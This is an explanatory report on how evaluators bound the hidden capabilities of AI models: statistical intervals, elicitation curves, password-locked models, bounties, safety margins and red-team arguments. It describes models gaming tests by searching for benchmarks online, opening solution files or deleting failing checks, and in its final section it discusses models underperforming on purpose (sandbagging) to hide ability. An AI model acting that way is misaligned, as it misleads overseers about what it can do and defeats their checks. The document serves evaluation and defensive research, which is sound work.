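Choosing the best of many prompts can inflate a development score. Suppose 40 prompts are equally good, each with a true score of 42, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 48 on average, even though no prompt is better than the others.

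The held-out test removes this inflation, but overfitting can still make the test score too low. If testers train an agent so narrowly on the development tasks that it applies the same routine everywhere, it may do worse on new tasks than a less specialised agent. Its low score would be falsely reassuring. METR therefore recommends that testers who suspect overfitting also run a version with less tuning.

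The pattern of results can reveal other faults. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. A low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while some success on very hard ones may mean that the model can guess the answer. In an example from METR, repeated runs of a task marked out of ten score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8. Such uneven scores might mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the software crashes in some runs.

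To find memorised answers, testers can look for long passages copied from published solutions, high scores despite poor reasoning, or a complete working program written in one attempt on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. If the evidence shows that memorisation significantly raised the score, METR has testers drop the task and reweight the rest. If excluding or rerunning tasks significantly lowers the total score, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

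NAAIMES warns that models can also cheat during the test by searching for the benchmark online, opening solution files left in the test environment or deleting the checks they are failing. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using software to scan transcripts for cheating. Scores can also come out too low if a hosting company serves a degraded version of the model. To catch this, testers can compare a small first run with published scores and investigate any large difference.

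Records of failed attempts also help bound the gap. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and AISI has its researchers report negative results. A reader who knows that 40 varied prompts added nothing has more reason to believe that another won't either. AISI's protocol also includes a baseline, a pilot study and checks for data leakage.

### What a flat curve can bound

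Suppose the company with the software test tries a new model on 100 tasks. The company adds solved examples to the prompt and measures each score on the test set. The threshold is still 50%.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 31% | 38% | 41% | 42% |

The curve has nearly levelled off 8 points below the threshold, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure that the model is below it. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is

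SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.42 and n at 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 32% to 52%. Given sampling error alone, the model's success rate on tasks of this kind could therefore be above 50%.

In a companion document to the guidelines, METR gives testers two choices when a safety argument depends on being 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, but the interval includes the threshold. They can treat the model as above the threshold, or they can rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a correction for stopping early.

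The correction is necessary because each extra check is another chance to get a reassuring result by luck. Suppose the model's true success rate is 50%. A single 95% interval will fall entirely below 50% about 2.5% of the time. If the company adds five equal batches of tasks one at a time, checks after each batch and stops at the first reassuring result, that risk rises to about 7%. Using a 99% interval at each of the five checks keeps the risk below 2.5%.

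Running the same tasks again also reduces only part of the uncertainty. According to METR, results vary between runs even when the testers set the model to always choose its most likely output. Repetition averages out this variation, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. If the model always solves the same 42 tasks and always fails the other 58, a thousand runs will all give 42%, and the interval for tasks of this kind will still be 32% to 52%. To narrow it, the company has to write new tasks. With a score of 42%, it would need about 147 tasks in total for a single 95% interval to fall below 50%, or about 253 with the 99% interval.

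The curve may also be less flat than it looks. The model solved one more task with 64 examples than with 16. Suppose it solved 8 tasks that it had failed with 16 examples, and failed 7 that it had solved. The formula for comparing two runs on the same questions then gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. If each fourfold increase in examples truly added 9 points, 256 examples would raise the score to 51%.

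If the measured scores are accurate, more examples won't help much. Successive fourfold increases in the number of examples raised the score by 7, 3 and 1 points. If each later gain is a third of the one before, all further gains add up to half a point, and the score stays below 43%.

Now suppose the company fine-tunes the model and it scores 55%. When the company prompted the model with examples, the score levelled off at 42%, but that limit applied only to this method. The curve shows how S(m, b) changes with the budget b when the method m is prompting with examples, so it gives no upper limit for any other method. Fine-tuning may level off too, and the fine-tuned model may score higher still with a better scaffold.

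The interval for 55% runs from about 45% to 65%, so it also includes the threshold. But the company's best estimate is now above the threshold, and under METR's rule it has to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless results from more tasks show otherwise.

In METR's own study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the agents' scores levelled off at different heights within the 500,000 tokens that METR allowed each agent per task. METR intended this budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. GPT-4's final scores ranged from 5% for the raw model to 38% with the best software. Someone who saw only the raw model's curve could have concluded that GPT-4 had reached its limit.

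### Calibrating the method on a hidden ability

The company can check its elicitation on a model whose hidden ability it already knows. METR suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score. It also recommends trying the procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4 at the time, to see whether the result is reasonable.

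Suppose the procedure recovers a share r of the hidden performance in locked models. If the same share applied to the new model, and elicitation with examples raised its score from S₀ to S₁, the full score would be

S_full = S₀ + (S₁ − S₀)/r

The company's score rose from 12% to 42%, a gain of 30 points. If the procedure recovers 90% of the hidden performance (r = 90%), the full score would be about 45%. If r is 60%, the full score would be 62%. The full score stays below 50% only if r is more than 79%.

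This calculation assumes that the new model's ability is about as easy to recover as the one in the locked models. Natural failures may be harder to repair than artificial locks, so good results with locked models are only a minimum requirement. If the procedure can't recover an ability that the company put there itself, its failure to find one in a new model is little evidence that the model lacks one.

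Using several very different kinds of lock would make the check stronger, because a procedure that recovers 90% from each is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model than one tested on a single kind. The company should use the lowest recovery rate for its bound, because it doesn't know which kind of lock the new model most resembles.

### Second teams and public bounties

METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the result. The most direct way to check this is to ask another team to try.

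Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two cases in which a second team achieved much higher scores than those first published. CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of security tests, originally reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory fault and 24% on a more advanced kind. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode CTF, published results had reached 40%, and a team at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks.

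These cases show that a published score can be far too low, but not how often this happens. Petrov and Volkov chose them because the improvements were large. A second team that spends five weeks and adds 2 points has less reason to publish, so the average gain from a second team is probably smaller than in these cases.

In March 2025, Palisade opened the work to anyone by offering $7,500 in prizes for AI agents in a capture-the-flag competition with 20 challenges. A week later, it invited the same teams to a larger competition with 62 challenges. Human teams competed in both.

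| Agent | First competition, 20 challenges | Second competition, 62 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | Did not enter | 3 |

Palisade had chosen the first set of challenges so that AI would solve about half, based on its React&Plan agent's results on older ones. That agent solved 14 of the 20, while four agents solved 19. In the second competition, Palisade's best agent solved 8% of the challenges and CAI solved 32%. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade hadn't designed its software to work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. In METR's terms this was a spurious failure, and Palisade would have had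 to fix it before treating the 8% as a measure of ability.

The first competition can't show how much effort good elicitation takes. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their software and Imperturbable's spent 17, but both solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which left almost no room for the extra work to raise the score. CAI's lead in the second competition suggests that its software was better suited to harder and more varied challenges, though that lead was only over Palisade's agents.

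Recruitment was also difficult. Palisade invited nine companies that build offensive security agents, and none accepted. Of five invitations to researchers and leading AI developers, two succeeded, and four other entrants volunteered. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, unless the sponsor can show that capable teams tried. The prize amount doesn't show this, since an entrant may have put in far more work than the prize was worth, or almost none.

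Entrants in an open competition can choose their own models, so the result reflects the best combination of model and software and doesn't bound what any one model can do. To use a competition to bound an unreleased model's capabilities, the developer would have to give outsiders access to the model, and in biology it may not want to show them the tasks. It would be more practical to use a small second team under a confidentiality agreement and offer a bounty on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

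The company can learn more from a second team by comparing which tasks each team's system solved. Suppose both systems score 42%, but only 29 of the solved tasks are the same. Together they solve 55, so an attacker who had both systems and could recognise a correct answer would already be above the threshold. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many tasks such methods could solve:

estimated total = (42 × 42)/29 ≈ 61

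The first system solved 29 of the 42 tasks that the second system solved, or 69%. If it also solved 69% of all the tasks within reach, there are about 61 such tasks. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The calculation assumes that the systems' successes are independent and not due to luck. In practice, both systems will tend to solve the easier tasks, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

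### Safety margins from past gains

If testers can't find the best method, they can add a margin to the measured result to account for it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommend treating a measured dangerous ability as a lower bound and applying safeguards before a model reaches the level of concern. They reviewed improvements that developers can make after the main training run, such as tools, better prompts and choosing among several answers.

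To compare gains on different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted each one into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′/C

Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, which means many people could afford to make these improvements to a model they could never have trained.

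A company that knows how its scores rise with training compute can convert the CEG into a margin in points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points on the software test, the margin is 12 × log₁₀(CEG), or about 8 points for a CEG of 5 and 16 points for a CEG of 20. Adding these margins to the 42% score with examples gives 50% and 58%, so even the smaller margin brings the model to the threshold.

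The figures behind such a margin are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers instead of running experiments, and researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well. The measure can also exaggerate gains, because when more training hardly raises a score, even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For one maths test, a fitted trend gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, and Davidson and colleagues say some estimates from this method seem implausibly high.

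It is also unclear how the gains combine. If two techniques each have a gain of 5, multiplying them gives 25, but the combined gain could be lower because the second may solve many of the same tasks as the first. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to check. They list as an open question whether the total improvement has a ceiling.

METR measured gains directly in its 2024 study to help set such margins. OpenAI's post-training had added 26 points, and METR's work on tools and action selection added another 8. Adding 8 points to the company's 42% gives 50%, and adding 26 gives 68%. The 8-point margin is more appropriate for a model that already follows instructions and uses tools well, because it has already had most of the training that produced the 26-point gain.

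The 8-point gain is uncertain, however. METR's 95% intervals extend about 6 points on either side of the scores before and after its work. If the two results were independent, the interval for the gain would run from just below 0 to about 16 points. A cautious company would use the upper end, which gives 58%.

METR lists reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks likely to show differences between these agents, which could exaggerate the gains. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 more for ordinary tasks than for dangerous ones, so there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. METR could also fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it never trained the agents on human demonstrations. It expected substantial further improvement to be possible.

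A developer can also build the margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 approach, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. If the company's 42% were an average over many attempts, and the model succeeded at least 10% of the time on 57 of the 100 tasks, the model would meet the threshold under this rule. The rule covers improvements that make occasional successes reliable, but not ones that let a model do tasks it currently always fails.

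Margins also go out of date. In 2024, METR offered what it called a very conservative bound, based on the length of task a model could handle. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI was unlikely, even after a fourfold increase in training. By the following year, as Petrov and Volkov recount, METR had found that models could reliably do software tasks that take experts up to an hour. The two measures differ in detail, but the bound was evidently of little use for the leading models after about a year.

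Forecasting could help evaluators update margins more quickly. AISI sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to predict what later models will do, because a current model with heavy assistance may resemble a later model without it. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* attempts a forecast for use in risk assessments, but warns that it contains a lot of guess-work. A company can improve its forecasts by recording the margin it used for each model and later checking how much the model's score rose.

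### Can a red team stand in for attackers?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions behind these bounds. It separates what people could do with a model from what the model might do by itself. For people, the developer can have a red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, try to get dangerous work out of the model. The argument has four steps:

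1. The people who might misuse the model have a certain amount of skill, labour and access to published methods.
2. The red team has at least as much of each.
3. The model and the methods available for using it stay the same during the period that the test covers.
4. The red team's best result is therefore at least as good as anything those people could achieve.

Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. They may be less capable than the open-source community, but they can read the same published research as the terrorists, so they keep their advantage when someone publishes a better scaffold.

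The second step compares the red team's people and resources with the attackers', which a company can check more easily than the limits of a model. The comparison still depends on knowing who the attackers are, and a large team can be weaker than a small one if it lacks a crucial skill. The result also covers only the tasks the red team attempts. These are usually safer substitutes for the harmful tasks, so the developer needs a separate argument that failure on the substitutes implies failure at causing the harm.

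The third step fails over time. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to represent everything the machine-learning community will ever invent. If the developer keeps the model on secure servers, it can treat each period between tests as fixed and repeat the test when methods improve. The margin then has to cover the improvement between one test and the next, plus the time it takes to respond:

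margin needed = monthly gain × (months between tests + months to respond)

Suppose new methods add 2 points every six months, the company tests every six months, and it needs three months to tighten its safeguards. The company then needs a margin of (2/6) × 9 = 3 points, so the upper end of the interval must be no higher than 47%. If the model scores 42%, the company would need about 375 tasks to get the interval that narrow. Testing more often reduces the number of tasks needed, but each round takes money and staff time.

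### When the model may be underperforming on purpose

If a model hides its ability, even a skilled red team can get poor work from it, and it might do better once deployed. Redwood Research offers two arguments a developer could make to rule this out.

One argument for bounding the gap relies on prompting a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating an average person. It then argues that training the model to be helpful removes most of these causes, because they would also appear during that training. The developer still has to show that targeted underperformance on a few important tasks is unlikely. It could point out that the model's scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that the model does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as expected.

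Such evidence is indirect. A sudden dip below the trend would be suspicious, but many abilities don't follow a smooth trend even in honest models. Redwood Research also relied on its view that models at the time could barely reason about when to underperform. This argument weakens as models improve.

The other argument uses fine-tuning on the dangerous ability:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
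2. Underperforming on the training tasks gives the model a worse training score.
3. When underperformance worsens the training score, training removes it, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

Scarce data threatens the first premise. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, no split will help, because that task is either in the test set, where training never corrects it, or in the training set, where the developer never tests it. The developer could write several versions of each task and split them between the sets. But making the sets more alike increases the chance that training teaches the ability, while making them less alike gives the model more room to underperform only on the test.

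Weak demonstrations threaten the second premise, because a model can get a perfect training score by imitating someone less capable than itself. Redwood Research thinks people can match the model's performance for some time by putting more effort into each demonstration. A person could spend a week on an answer that the model writes in five minutes. If the model is far beyond human ability, even a week might not be enough, and graders might not recognise its best work.

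A competent demonstrator can also teach the wrong approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. A model that works best through many quick trials could do worse if it copied a person who thinks for an hour and tries once. Reinforcement learning can find approaches that people wouldn't demonstrate, unless the model avoids trying them. Testers can suggest an approach and check that the model follows it, but only if they think of the approach themselves.

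The third premise is most plausible when a model underperforms out of simple habit, and the experiments with locked models support it. However, in those experiments researchers can hide only abilities they have already seen. Redwood Research describes a model that learns as it works and becomes much better over a month, despite being trained only on tasks lasting a few days. Its developer might be unable to bring out that ability through training, and couldn't build a locked model to test for it without first observing it.
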